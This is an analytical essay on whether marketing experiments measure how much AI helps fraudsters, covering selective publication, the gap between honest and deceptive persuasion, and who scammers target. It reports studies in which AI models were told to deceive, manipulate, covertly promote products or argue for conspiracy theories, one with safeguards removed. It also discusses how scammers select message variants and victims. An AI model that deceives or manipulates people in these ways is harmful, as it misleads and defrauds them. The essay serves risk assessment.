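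Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), a paper on online experiments, explains that the bias is usually larger when the data are noisier, the threshold a result must pass is higher, or the true effect is smaller. For example, someone who reports only lifts above 10% can never correctly report a true lift of 3%. The bias also builds up across tests. *MUSE* (2025) cites work by Lee and Shen showing that a company that adds up the gains from only its significant tests will overestimate their total effect.

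Marketing reports often focus on the best results. Swayable, a company that tests political advertisements, says in *Six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026* that the average performance of advertisements on each issue is not very useful, and it draws its lesson from the top 10%. If Swayable picked those advertisements by their measured effects, some of them were lucky and would do worse in a second test.

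Among the AI studies, the 19% gain for AI-made banners is fairly vulnerable to chance, because each of the ten conditions had so few clicks that a comparison between two of them has a standard error of around 7 points. The charity result is much safer. The AI's lead of 14.7 pence over the canvassers is more than eight standard errors from zero, which is too large to explain by choosing among a few comparisons.

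### Unpublished results

Companies and researchers also choose which tests to publish. A vendor such as Dataïads has little reason to write a blog post about a customer whose clicks fell. Larger companies also publish tests of their own products. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that writes advertisements. Meta's staff trained the model and ran the A/B test, and all the authors are current or former Meta employees. The result may well be correct, but outsiders can't tell how many similar tests Meta ran and didn't publish.

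Academics who depend on a partner's data have a related problem, because the partner may refuse to release a result. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, write that a political campaign might refuse either to avoid embarrassment over a failure or to hide a success from the opposition. Researchers may also not bother to write up a test that found nothing.

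The size of the resulting bias is hard to know without a record of every test. Two American "nudge units" kept one. These teams try to change people's behaviour on behalf of government agencies with light touches such as a reminder or a simpler letter. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) obtained the results of every trial the two units had run since 2015 and analysed 126 that measured a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone got a vaccine. The trials covered more than 23 million people. They compared these with 26 nudge trials from academic journals.

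The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the sender wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials (a relative increase of 33.5%), but by 1.4 points in the complete record (8.1%). The journal trials were much smaller, with a median of 484 people per nudge against 10,006 in the complete record, so they could reliably detect only large effects. Papers whose best result barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance were over four times as common as those whose best result barely missed it. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of being written up and published.

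The nudges also differed. The journal trials more often involved in-person contact, while the units mostly sent letters and emails. In the final 2022 version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges. So roughly 5 of the 7.3 points came from selective publication, and about 2 probably came from some methods working better than others. AI persuasion may show a similar mixture, since conversations have produced larger gains than banners.

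The published record also led people who knew it to expect effects that were too large. Before the results came out, DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and others to predict the average effect in the nudge units' trials. The median guess was 4 percentage points, nearly three times the true figure. People whose job was running nudge trials came closer, guessing 1.95 points.

The gap is even larger for television advertising. In *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021) used the same method to estimate the effect of advertising on sales for 288 brands of consumer goods, and reported the results for every brand. The mean elasticity, the percentage change in sales when advertising rises by 1%, was 0.023. The median was 0.014, and two thirds of the estimates did not differ significantly from zero. Earlier reviews of published studies had found averages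 above 0.15. A brand that doubles its advertising would sell about 11% more at an elasticity of 0.15, but only 1.6% more at 0.023.

Selective publication may not account for the whole difference. Shapiro and colleagues relied on quirks in how companies buy television time, which make some of the variation in advertising close to random, rather than on experiments. The earlier studies used a variety of methods. A 1995 paper by Lodish and colleagues, which Shapiro and colleagues discuss, provides a useful check. It summarised randomised tests for 141 brands, almost certainly without selecting them by result, and found an average of 0.05 for established products, which is twice the newer estimate but a third of the published average.

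Hewitt and colleagues analysed every political advertising experiment of a certain type that Swayable had run for 51 Democratic and left-leaning campaigns in 2018 and 2020. This archive covers 146 experiments, 617 video advertisements and over 500,000 people. On average, an advertisement moved people's stated voting intentions by 2.3 percentage points in 2018, 1.2 points in the 2020 congressional and state races, and 0.8 points in the 2020 presidential race. No matching set of published studies exists, so the archive can't be used to measure how much selective publication inflates results in this field. Even a complete record can mislead, because the campaigns measured intentions in a survey straight after people had watched the video, and *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* puts effects in these surveys at about 100 times those in the field.

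Nobody has assembled a complete archive of AI marketing tests, so we don't know how much their published lifts are inflated. Published nudges looked six times too effective, but it would be a mistake to divide every AI lift by six, because selection inflates results most when samples are small, and several of the AI tests were very large. Some disappointing results were also published, such as those for the advertisements on X and the personalised text on Meta. Exner and colleagues distrust individual A/B tests, which they describe as snapshots of particular settings, and instead used the records of a whole platform, so no advertiser could offer them only its best campaign. Figures from small tests that a vendor chose to publicise therefore deserve the heaviest discount.

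### Criminals also keep the best version

Even if published lifts are too high, estimates of malicious uplift based on them may not be, because criminals also select for what works. A fraud ring can send out many versions of a message, see which one brings in the most money, and drop the rest. The average effect of an AI-written message would then understate what the ring can achieve.

*Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on correcting for the winner's curse, distinguishes the gap between the winning version's measured and true effects from the loss the experimenter takes by picking that version when another was really the best. That loss depends only on which version the experimenter picks, however exaggerated the estimate. A criminal who overestimates a message's effect still collects whatever the message really brings in.

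Suppose that the true lifts of the 20 versions in the earlier example instead average zero with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that each measurement still has a standard error of 5 points. The version with the best result will now show a lift of about 13% on average. Half of that is luck, so its true lift is between 6% and 7%. Using the published 13% to measure misuse would overestimate it, while using the average of zero would miss a real gain. The relevant figure is the true effect of the version the criminal keeps, which a researcher can estimate by retesting that version on new people.

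Selecting the best messages helps more when messages differ more in their true effects. In the archive that Hewitt and colleagues studied, the true effects of the advertisements had a standard deviation of about half their average, so it was common for one to be 50% more persuasive than the average. The usual theories about tone, emotion or messenger did not reliably predict which advertisements these would be, so campaigns had to test them. Hewitt and colleagues simulated a campaign that gains one vote for every $200 it spends on untested advertisements. With $5 million, it would gain 25,000 votes without testing, and about 15,200 more if it spent the optimal share of its budget on tests. With $1 million, it would gain 5,000 votes without testing, and only about 1,600 more with it. They assumed that the differences between advertisements shrink in the field in the same proportion as the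 average effect, which nobody has checked.

However, fraudsters could test their messages before they had AI, so not all of the benefit of testing is uplift from AI. AI helps them more if its messages are better on average, if they vary more, or if it lets fraudsters try more of them. Each advertisement in the simulated campaign cost $15,000 to produce, whereas another version of an AI-written email costs almost nothing. If scam messages varied as much as these political advertisements, the best of 5 would be about 1.6 times as effective as the average, and the best of 50 about 2.1 times. Going from 5 to 50 versions would then make the fraudster's best message about a third more effective, even if AI wrote no better than the fraudster. An A/B test of one AI message against one human message would not measure this gain.

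That calculation holds only if the fraudster can tell which message is best, and a small operation usually can't. If each version brings in ten payments, the standard error of a comparison between two versions is about 45 points, which would hide most real differences. A large operation could get much clearer results, and even a small one could learn from replies or clicks, which are more frequent than payments. Selecting the best message therefore probably helps big fraud operations more than small ones, as it does with campaigns in the simulation.

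Publication may favor the opposite kind of result in studies of harmful uses. A company that finds its AI doubles sales will want to publicize it, but a developer that finds its model greatly helps fraudsters has reasons to keep at least the details private, as developers already do with some of their uplift trials. A developer can more easily release a reassuring result. If the public sees the best marketing results and the mildest misuse results, marketing experiments will seem to overstate the danger more than they really do. Security companies have the opposite incentive, because alarming findings help them sell protection. The published evidence on misuse could therefore be biased in either direction overall, and there is no complete archive of those tests to check it against.

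## Do clicks, purchases and donations measure what matters in fraud and manipulation?

Clicks, purchases and donations measure how often people do what an honest sender wants. The evidence suggests that they only loosely indicate how often people would fall for a dishonest one. An AI that is good at honest persuasion is usually good at misleading people too, but the size of its advantage depends on the topic, what it asks people to do and whether it is telling the truth.

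### How a sale differs from a fraud

The table compares typical cases. There are exceptions, such as a romance scam that lasts longer than most people's dealings with a shop.

| | Sale or donation | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Mostly true, or at least defensible | False where it matters |
| Identity | A real shop or charity | An invented or stolen one |
| Commitment | Usually one fairly small choice | Often a series of growing payments |
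| Relationship | The seller wants the customer to come back | The fraudster takes the money and leaves |
| Later judgement | Most people would stand by the choice | The victim would undo it on learning the truth |

These differences don't all bias an estimate of uplift in the same direction. False claims give a fraudster an advantage over an honest seller, but fraudsters already lied before they had AI. Uplift in fraud depends on how much AI outperforms a human when both are lying, which could be more or less than when both are honest.

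Sales tests don't measure any help AI gives with false identities, because their messages come from a genuine sender. In the fundraising experiment, the AI and the canvassers both asked on behalf of Save the Children, so the charity's good name helped them equally. A fraudster has to fake a good name, and AI may make the fake more convincing.

A click is also only a single decision, whereas an investment fraud may need the victim to reply, open an account, pay in a small sum and then pay in larger ones. Suppose a fraud has five steps and half of the remaining targets take each one, so about 3% reach the end. If AI raises the rate to 60% at every step, a relative increase of 20%, nearly 8% reach the end, and completed frauds rise by about 150%. If AI improves only the opening message, the click-through rate rises by the same amount, but completed frauds rise by only about 20%, or less if the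 extra people it draws in are warier than the rest.

A shop also has reasons not to pressure customers too much, because those who regret a purchase can return it and go elsewhere. Fang and colleagues found no rise in returns when a shopping platform added AI, so their experiments tested a system working within those limits. The experiments didn't measure how much more money the same system could take from customers for an operator who never gives refunds.

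Researchers can test whether people stand by a choice once they know all the facts. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The search engine listed sponsored books near the top, and 22.4% of its users picked one, close to the 20% expected by chance. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to pick sponsored books, 61.2% did.

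Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. About a third kept the book, and this share did not differ significantly between search and chatbot. The AI had nearly tripled one measure of sales without detectably changing another. A publisher that pays for promotion cares which book people take, but a fraudster needs people to give up money they would otherwise have kept, which is closer to the measure that didn't move. (With about 400 people in each condition, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points.)

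The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. Among those the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share keeping a sponsored book fell by about 5 points, or roughly one in seven of the people who had kept one. Most stood by their choice, but they had little to regret compared with a victim of investment fraud, who learns that there was no investment. Sponsorship was random, so a sponsored book was as likely to suit a participant as any other book.

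### Persuasion and manipulation

The books were real, but the chatbot hid its motive, so it is not obvious whether this was ordinary marketing or manipulation. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) offers a widely applicable way to identify manipulation. It defines persuasion as any influence on beliefs or actions that a person could in theory resist, and divides it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's ability to decide for themselves. Deception is the kind of manipulation that creates false beliefs.

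El-Sayed and colleagues also separate harm done by the process from harm done by the outcome. Manipulation harms people's autonomy even if things turn out well. Honest persuasion can still lead to a harmful outcome, as when an AI gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily and unintentionally sets off an eating disorder. Fraud usually involves both kinds of harm. The book-selling chatbot arguably did some harm through its process but very little through its outcome.

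Clicks, purchases and donations don't record how people were persuaded. A donation counts as one conversion whether the donor found the argument sound or gave in to manufactured guilt. A marketing test could therefore show that AI raises more money than a person without showing whether it did so by manipulating people.

Classifying the method is also hard. El-Sayed and colleagues admit that their distinction is "hard to sustain in practice", giving the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while also shaming a client about their body. Their list of mechanisms that can contribute to harmful persuasion includes standard sales techniques such as anchoring (showing a high price first so that the next one seems low), decoys (adding a poor option to make another look better) and default choices.

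Akbulut and colleagues, who build on this framework, count "false urgency" as a manipulative cue, but they define it as any pressure that comes from stressing a short deadline or creating a sense of scarcity, even if the deadline is real. A shop that truthfully announces that its sale ends on Sunday could meet this definition, and so could a fraudster who warns that a bank account will close within the hour. Their definition of an appeal to guilt includes making people feel that they are behaving badly by not acting, which would cover many charity appeals.

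Manipulation can also be lawful. As Akbulut and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Marketing data therefore includes some manipulation as well as benign persuasion, which makes it somewhat more relevant to manipulation, but nobody can tell how much more unless the researchers also record the methods the AI used.

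Hiding the motive can make a chatbot less persuasive. When Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to conceal that it was promoting anything, the share of people who picked a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, erasing more than half of the chatbot's advantage over search. People's accuracy in detecting the promoted books, already low at 17.9%, fell to 9.5%. A fraudster might not lose as much persuasiveness, because a fake bank official can hide who they are and still push very hard.

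### From opinions to actions

Researchers can check whether one measure stands in for another by using both in the same experiment. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants chatted with an AI for about seven minutes, while a control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address.

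The AI raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and by 19.7 points in another that tried new persuasion strategies. It also increased support for the petitions, but the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that won the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across the first experiment's 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across the other experiment's eight strategies.

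Those correlations are imprecise. By a standard calculation, 15 data points are compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.5 in either direction, and eight are compatible with almost any correlation. The eight strategies also raised signing by fairly similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, which would make any correlation hard to detect.

There is better evidence that opinions and actions respond to different things. In the first experiment, telling the AI to argue with facts about the issue nearly tripled its effect on support for the petition, compared with other instructions. But it made almost no difference to signing, which rose by about 12 points with the factual approach and 13 without it. In the other experiment, the factual approach was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

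This counts in favour of marketing data, which at least records actions. But the AI's effect on one action may not predict its effect on another. In the first experiment, participants could also choose whether a donation went to the group behind the petition or to a different charity. The AI raised the share who stayed with the group by 11.3 percentage points, about as much as it raised signing. Neither choice cost participants any money. When they had to give up part of their own bonus, the AI increased the donation by only 4.9% of the bonus, or about 8 pence. It also persuaded them to make 2.3 more clicks, out of a possible 100, in a tedious task that raised money, but this gain was no longer significant when a petition on child poverty was excluded. The units differ, so the comparison is rough, but the AI seems to have had less influence on actions that required more money or effort, and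 fraud requires a lot from its victims.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the petition, so the AI was mostly getting people to act on views they held. Some frauds work this way, such as a fake charity that approaches people who want to help after an earthquake. Others have to create a belief first, such as that the victim's savings must be moved to a "safe account". Donations to a well-known charity are probably a better guide to how much AI helps with fake charity appeals than with frauds that depend on creating a new belief.

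### From true answers to false ones

Researchers can compare honest and dishonest persuasion directly by using questions that have right answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Some took it alone, and the others chatted about each question with either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. A random draw decided whether the partner had to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money for succeeding.

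| Partner argued for | Followed the AI | Followed the human | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 points |
| The wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 points |

The AI's lead was about three times as large when it was misleading people as when it was persuading them honestly. Anyone who had tested only honest persuasion would have seriously underestimated its advantage at deception.

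Part of this difference may come from the quiz, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. People who took it alone got about 70% of the answers right, so an honest persuader had less room to raise the score than a dishonest one had to lower it. The size of the difference also depends on how it is measured. Relative to the scores of people working alone, honest advice raised scores by 12.2 points when it came from the AI and 7.8 when it came from a human. Dishonest advice lowered them by 15.1 and 7.8 points, respectively. By this measure, the AI had 1.6 times the human effect when honest and 1.9 times when dishonest, a much smaller difference than the table suggests.

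A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 had a similar result. The model beat the human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers. That comparison is weaker because the humans came from the earlier experiment, and participants were not randomly assigned between the two experiments.

Claude's lead over the humans also shrank, from about 13 points on the first question to about 4 by the tenth. Nearly all the decline came when it argued for wrong answers. After people had confidently rejected one of its false arguments, they followed its advice less often on later questions (60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%). Rejecting a human's false argument had no detectable effect on how often people followed that human afterwards.

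The fading offers limited reassurance about long scams, because the quiz made the AI argue for the wrong answer about half the time, including on questions where the quiz taker already knew better. A competent fraudster tells the truth about most things and lies about what the victim can't check. The fading shows that people stop trusting an AI they have caught lying, but not how often a victim would catch one in a real fraud. A test with a single purchase or donation would not measure how often victims catch lies or how much trust they lose afterward.

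### From one subject to another

Akbulut and colleagues measured process and outcome separately in experiments in the UK, the US and India on finance, health and public policy. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and told one version not to deceive anyone and the other to use manipulative cues. Other participants instead read information cards, which also favoured one side.

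A second AI model searched the conversations about public policy for eight cues, including appeals to fear, false promises and attempts to make people doubt the sources around them. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of responses from the version instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% from the version without those instructions.

This large difference in method produced little difference in results. By the paper's counts, 40.3% of the people who talked with the manipulative version signed a petition that suited its goal, compared with 38.8% of those who talked with the other version and 33.6% of those who read the cards. The two versions of the AI showed no significant difference in donations or in either of the two kinds of belief change measured in public policy.

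In the other subjects, an AI instructed to manipulate was sometimes more effective than one using ordinary persuasion. In health, participants compared two invented food supplements. Among those whose preference the AI tried to change, the manipulative version succeeded with 55% and the other version with 41%. In finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening a preference people already had.

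The count of cues is uncertain. The AI judge was right about 95% of clear examples, but it agreed with human reviewers on only 57% of a set full of borderline cases. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while blaming an out-group was associated with more. The AI may have resorted to fear when someone was already resisting, so the correlation doesn't show that frightening people backfires.

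The results for money varied a lot between topics. Compared with the cards, the manipulative version raised the share of people who committed some of their bonus by about 10 percentage points in finance, 3 in public policy and 1 in health. Only the finance result was statistically significant. Using it to predict the health result would have overestimated the effect by a factor of about eight, although the health estimate is imprecise. The finance measure is also flawed because participants put their bonus into whatever investment plan they had settled on, so someone who rejected the AI's advice and invested in their own plan counted as a success for the AI.

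Results differed by country on every outcome in every subject. In health and public policy, Indian participants were more likely than British or American ones to commit money, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less often. These figures combine people who talked with the AI and people who read the cards, so they may reflect a general willingness to give rather than a response to AI.

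Participants in these experiments thought they were giving up real money for funds, supplements and campaign groups that did not exist. In that respect, the experiments were closer to fraud than any marketing test. But people who read the cards were offered the same fake ones, so the comparison measures how well the AI argued, not whether AI could make a fake organisation more believable.

### Does lying need different skills?

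The best counterargument is that liars and honest persuaders need the same abilities. Both have to write fluently, answer objections and keep producing specific claims. If listeners can't tell which claims are true, an AI that excels at honest persuasion should also excel at dishonest persuasion once told to lie.

In their experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes in opinion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether listeners felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. The researchers did not randomly assign persuaders to make false claims, so these findings are correlational, but they suggest that listeners are poor at filtering out falsehoods.

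Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed then argued for or against it. Belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it debunked it. The two effects did not differ significantly in size. The standard GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, produced similar results.

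These averages support the reply well, but two details of the same experiments count against it. Debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, while promotion moved only 7% that far. Fraud probably depends more on a few people becoming completely convinced than on many becoming slightly less sceptical. Costello and colleagues also had participants write mock social media posts. Debunking had a large effect on the posts but promotion had little, so again a shift in belief largely failed to carry over to something closer to action.

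Whether lying makes a message more persuasive depends on the conclusion it argues for. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of experiments on 707 British political issues, tested a model instructed to fabricate information. The model was no more persuasive than when it was instructed to use facts. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit from lying.

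When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its ability to promote conspiracy theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to debunk them hardly changed. Someone arguing about high-speed rail can find true facts for either side and has little need to invent any. But few true facts support a false conspiracy theory, and none show that a non-existent fund pays 20% a month. A fraudster therefore needs a model that will make false claims, and an honest sales test doesn't measure whether it will.

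The reply therefore suggests that results for true claims largely carry over to false ones, at least for beliefs. It makes it unlikely that an AI would persuade strangers well while honest but become useless once it started lying. It is weaker evidence that AI's advantage over humans is the same size in both cases. Costello and colleagues found similar effects in both directions, but they had no human persuaders for comparison, so their results don't measure AI's lead over a human liar, and how much AI would help an existing fraudster depends on that lead. Liu and colleagues did make that comparison, and found that AI's lead was larger for deception than for honesty, slightly or much larger depending on the measure.

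The reply also barely addresses the other rows of the table. We can't infer from shared conversational skill how much AI helps to fake an identity, or whether someone who gives away 50 pence of a bonus would also transfer their savings. A large marketing gain is a good reason to suspect that AI could help a fraudster in conversation, but we can't use it to work out how many more victims there would be or how much they would lose.

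## Are the people who see advertisements like the people criminals target?

The two groups are probably different. Advertisers show their messages to large audiences, while many fraudsters look for the few people who have money and are easy to deceive. This difference could matter a great deal, because AI might help a lot with one group and very little with the other, and an ordinary A/B test measures only the average effect.

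### Carrying an average over to other people

Researchers can sometimes correct for a difference between the people in an experiment and the people they want to know about. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to use in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works better at some ages than at others, the Los Angeles average will be wrong for New York. But suppose the trial measured the effect separately in each age group, and people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities. The researcher can then multiply the effect in each group by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the results:

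Effect in the target population = Σ (effect in group *g*) × (group *g*'s share of the target population)

The target population is the people criminals approach. Demographers have used this kind of reweighting for about a century, and the arithmetic is easy, but it gives the right answer only under two conditions. The groups have to capture everything that changes the effect and is more common in one population than in the other. Every group in the target population also has to appear in the experiment, because reweighting requires a measured effect for each group.

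To see what can go wrong, suppose 95% of a shop's customers are wary and 5% are susceptible. A human-written message gets a response from 1% of the wary customers and 4% of the susceptible ones, or 1.15% overall. The shop then tests an AI-written message, and 1.245% respond, a lift of about 8%. The table gives two of the many ways this could have happened.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Wary people | 1% → 1.1% | 1% → 1% |
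| Susceptible people | 4% → 4% | 4% → 5.9% |
| The shop's customers (5% susceptible) | 1.15% → 1.245%, a lift of 8% | 1.15% → 1.245%, a lift of 8% |
| A fraudster's targets (40% susceptible) | 2.2% → 2.26%, a lift of 3% | 2.2% → 2.96%, a lift of 35% |

The shop can't tell which world it is in and doesn't need to, because it gains the same number of customers in both. But if 40% of a fraudster's targets are susceptible, AI brings the fraudster 6 extra responses per 10,000 people in world A and 76 in world B. Applying the shop's 8% lift to the fraudster would overestimate the true lift about threefold in world A and underestimate it about fourfold in world B. A bigger test of the same kind wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 8% more precisely.

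The formula works on response rates, not lifts. In world B, the lift is zero among wary people and 47.5% among susceptible people. Weighting these lifts by 60% and 40% gives 19% instead of the correct 35%. This is too low because susceptible people already supply most of the fraudster's responses.

### Susceptibility is hard to observe

A shop that knew which customers were susceptible could work out which world it was in if its test were large enough. A test with 1,000 people per version would include about 50 susceptible people in each group. In world B, the shop would get about two responses from the susceptible people in one group and three from those in the other. With 500,000 people per version, it would get about 1,000 and 1,475.

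Shops don't usually know this about their customers. They may know someone's age, sex and past purchases, and could reweight by those instead. Pearl and Bareinboim show the danger of this by changing their example. Suppose the Los Angeles trial recorded people's language skills instead of their age, and that these skills are related to age but don't themselves affect how well the treatment works. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, a New Yorker with a given score will tend to be younger than someone in Los Angeles with the same score, and so will respond differently. If the two cities also have the same mix of ages, the Los Angeles result should be applied to New York without any reweighting. The researcher can't learn this from the data, because nobody recorded age, and so has to know why the scores differ.

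Age could mislead a fraud researcher in the same way. Suppose that in world B 10% of the shop's customers over 65 are susceptible, so AI raises the response rate in that age group by 0.19 percentage points. If 60% of the over-65s on a fraudster's list of lonely people are susceptible, AI would raise their response rate by 1.14 points. Reweighting the shop's results by age would not account for this sixfold difference.

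Some evidence suggests that basic facts about a person predict susceptibility poorly. Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, asked 1,000 Kenyans to tell real scam texts from genuine messages sent by banks and phone companies. A statistical model that included sex, age, education, income and employment explained only about 5% of the variation in people's scores on the first six messages. A score out of six is a noisy measure, so these characteristics may predict real ability somewhat better. Even so, reweighting a sample by them would probably leave most of the differences in susceptibility uncorrected.

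### Differences in setting

*Elements of External Validity* (Egami and Hartman, 2023) lists population, treatment, outcome and context as the four dimensions of external validity. Reweighting a sample to resemble the people criminals target can correct only for differences in population. The effect of a message can change even if the people are identical. For example, someone who responds warmly to a charity's appeal on a research website might ignore the same words from an unknown number.

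A few experiments often aren't enough to determine how much the context matters. AI had a large advantage in the charity conversations but a small one in most advertising tests. That difference could come from the two-way format, the participants' willingness to talk, or both. A romance scam is also a conversation, but the target has not signed up for it. Predicting AI's advantage there requires knowing how much of the difference came from conversation alone, and comparing these two kinds of experiment gives only the combined effect of conversation and willingness.

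*A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong, 2026) shows what a researcher can still conclude in this position. In its simplest example, two features of a setting together add 1.2 to an effect. If the researcher assumes that neither feature adds or subtracts more than 1, each must add between 0.2 and 1. If the limit is 2, each could add anywhere from −0.8 to 2, and the researcher can't tell whether a given feature raises or lowers the effect. Recruiting more people for the same two experiments would not narrow the range, but an experiment in a third setting could. Even then, the calculation assumes that the features' contributions add together.

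The problem gets worse as the list of relevant features grows. Boyarsky and colleagues use trials of small loans in six countries to predict the effect in a seventh. Six trials give five comparisons, but their model has nine terms for things like interest rates and loan sizes. Marketing and fraud probably differ in at least as many ways.

### Direction and size

The direction of an effect carries over to other groups more easily than its size. If AI raises the response rate in every group, any mixture of those groups will show an increase too. AI brings the fraudster extra responses in both World A and World B, though the numbers differ by a factor of more than ten. In *Sign-Congruence, External Validity, and Replication*, Slough and Tyson (2025) say that a mechanism has exact external validity if it produces the same effect in different settings, and sign-congruent external validity if it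 produces effects in the same direction.

The effect can still reverse direction if AI helps with some people and hurts with others. Suppose an AI-written message's polish raises the response rate from 1% to 1.2% among wary people but lowers it from 4% to 3.5% among susceptible people, who prefer something more personal. The shop's responses would rise by about 14%, while the fraudster's would fall by about 4%. Real audiences can split this way. In El Fraihi and colleagues' test, one kind of personalised text put off older people but had no significant effect overall.

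Slough and Tyson show that agreement or disagreement between two studies is evidence about external validity only if the studies make the same comparison and measure the outcome in the same way. AI lost to big brands' commercials in the Ipsos test and beat the canvassers in the charity experiment, but this doesn't show that the two audiences respond differently to AI, because the baselines, formats and outcomes all differed. If a sales test and a fraud study both find that AI helps, their agreement is weak evidence of external validity when one compares AI with a professional and the other compares it with no message. Adding more studies reduces random error but doesn't remove errors caused by mismatched designs.

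### Why a scammer might want fewer replies

A fraudster's choice of message also affects who is in the target population. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses this idea to explain why so many emails that promise a share of a fortune mention Nigeria, even though the country had become notorious for this kind of scam. In one online collection, 51% of such emails mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. A scammer who wanted as many replies as possible would surely have named a different place.

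Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, points out that replies cost the scammer money. Sending the first email is almost free, but everyone who answers takes up hours of the scammer's time, and most of them eventually become suspicious or refuse to pay. Let *d* be the share of people who would pay if the scammer pursued them, *G* the net gain from each of those people, and *C* the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if:

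*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of people would pay, for example, each of them must bring in more than 99 times the cost of a wasted attempt for the scam to make a profit. An absurd story helps because it puts off people who would have dropped out later, so a larger share of those who reply will pay. Herley argues that a more believable email would attract more replies, including more from people who would pay, but would earn the scammer less.

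This example uses invented figures. Each person who pays is worth $1,000, and the two lower rows differ only in the cost of a wasted conversation.

| | Implausible email | Plausible email |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 100 | 2,000 |
| People who pay | 20 | 30 |
| Profit if a wasted conversation costs $20 | $18,400 | −$9,400 |
| Profit if a wasted conversation costs $0.20 | $19,984 | $29,606 |

In an A/B test, the plausible email would get 20 times as many replies and 50% more payments. But if each wasted conversation costs $20, sending it loses money.

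Herley reasoned from a model and had no testimony from scammers to check it against. The paper therefore shows that an implausible pitch can make business sense, but not that scammers chose it for that reason. Some may have copied emails that had worked for others.

### Cheap conversation widens the net

AI could handle the early part of these conversations much more cheaply than a person could. In the invented example, the scammer does better with the plausible email once a wasted conversation costs less than about $5.30, and then has no reason to drive people away.

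One of Herley's examples can be used to estimate how much this might matter. In it, 1% of a population would pay, and a scammer choosing between a random person who would pay and a random person who wouldn't can identify the one who would 90% of the time. A successful attack gains nine times what a failed one costs. The most profitable strategy is then to attack only 34% of the people who would pay and 1.3% of everyone else. If the cost of a failed attack fell to an eleventh of that, the same equations imply that the scammer should attack 82% of the people who would pay and 18% of everyone else. There would be about 2.4 times as many victims, even if the messages were no more persuasive.

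When conversation is cheap, the number of replies becomes a better guide to profit, and marketers measure something close to replies, so their data becomes more useful in one respect. But the target population now also includes many people whom the old email would have put off, and their share depends on how cheap AI makes each conversation. Someone who reweighted a marketing result to match the victims of past scams would therefore be using the wrong shares.

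### How scam compounds choose victims

Some evidence about how criminals select people comes from insiders. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people involved in romance-baiting scams, mainly in Southeast Asian compounds where criminal groups make trafficked people work. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and the rest included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The workers befriend or court a target over weeks or months, and then the group steers the target towards a fake cryptocurrency investment.

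These scams often open with a believable message, such as a text that appears to have gone to the wrong number. This fits Herley's model, because forced labour makes each reply cheap to handle. Scammers screen targets in the conversation that follows instead of through the opening message. One survivor described having to find out a target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience during the first few chats. The team then decided whether to continue.

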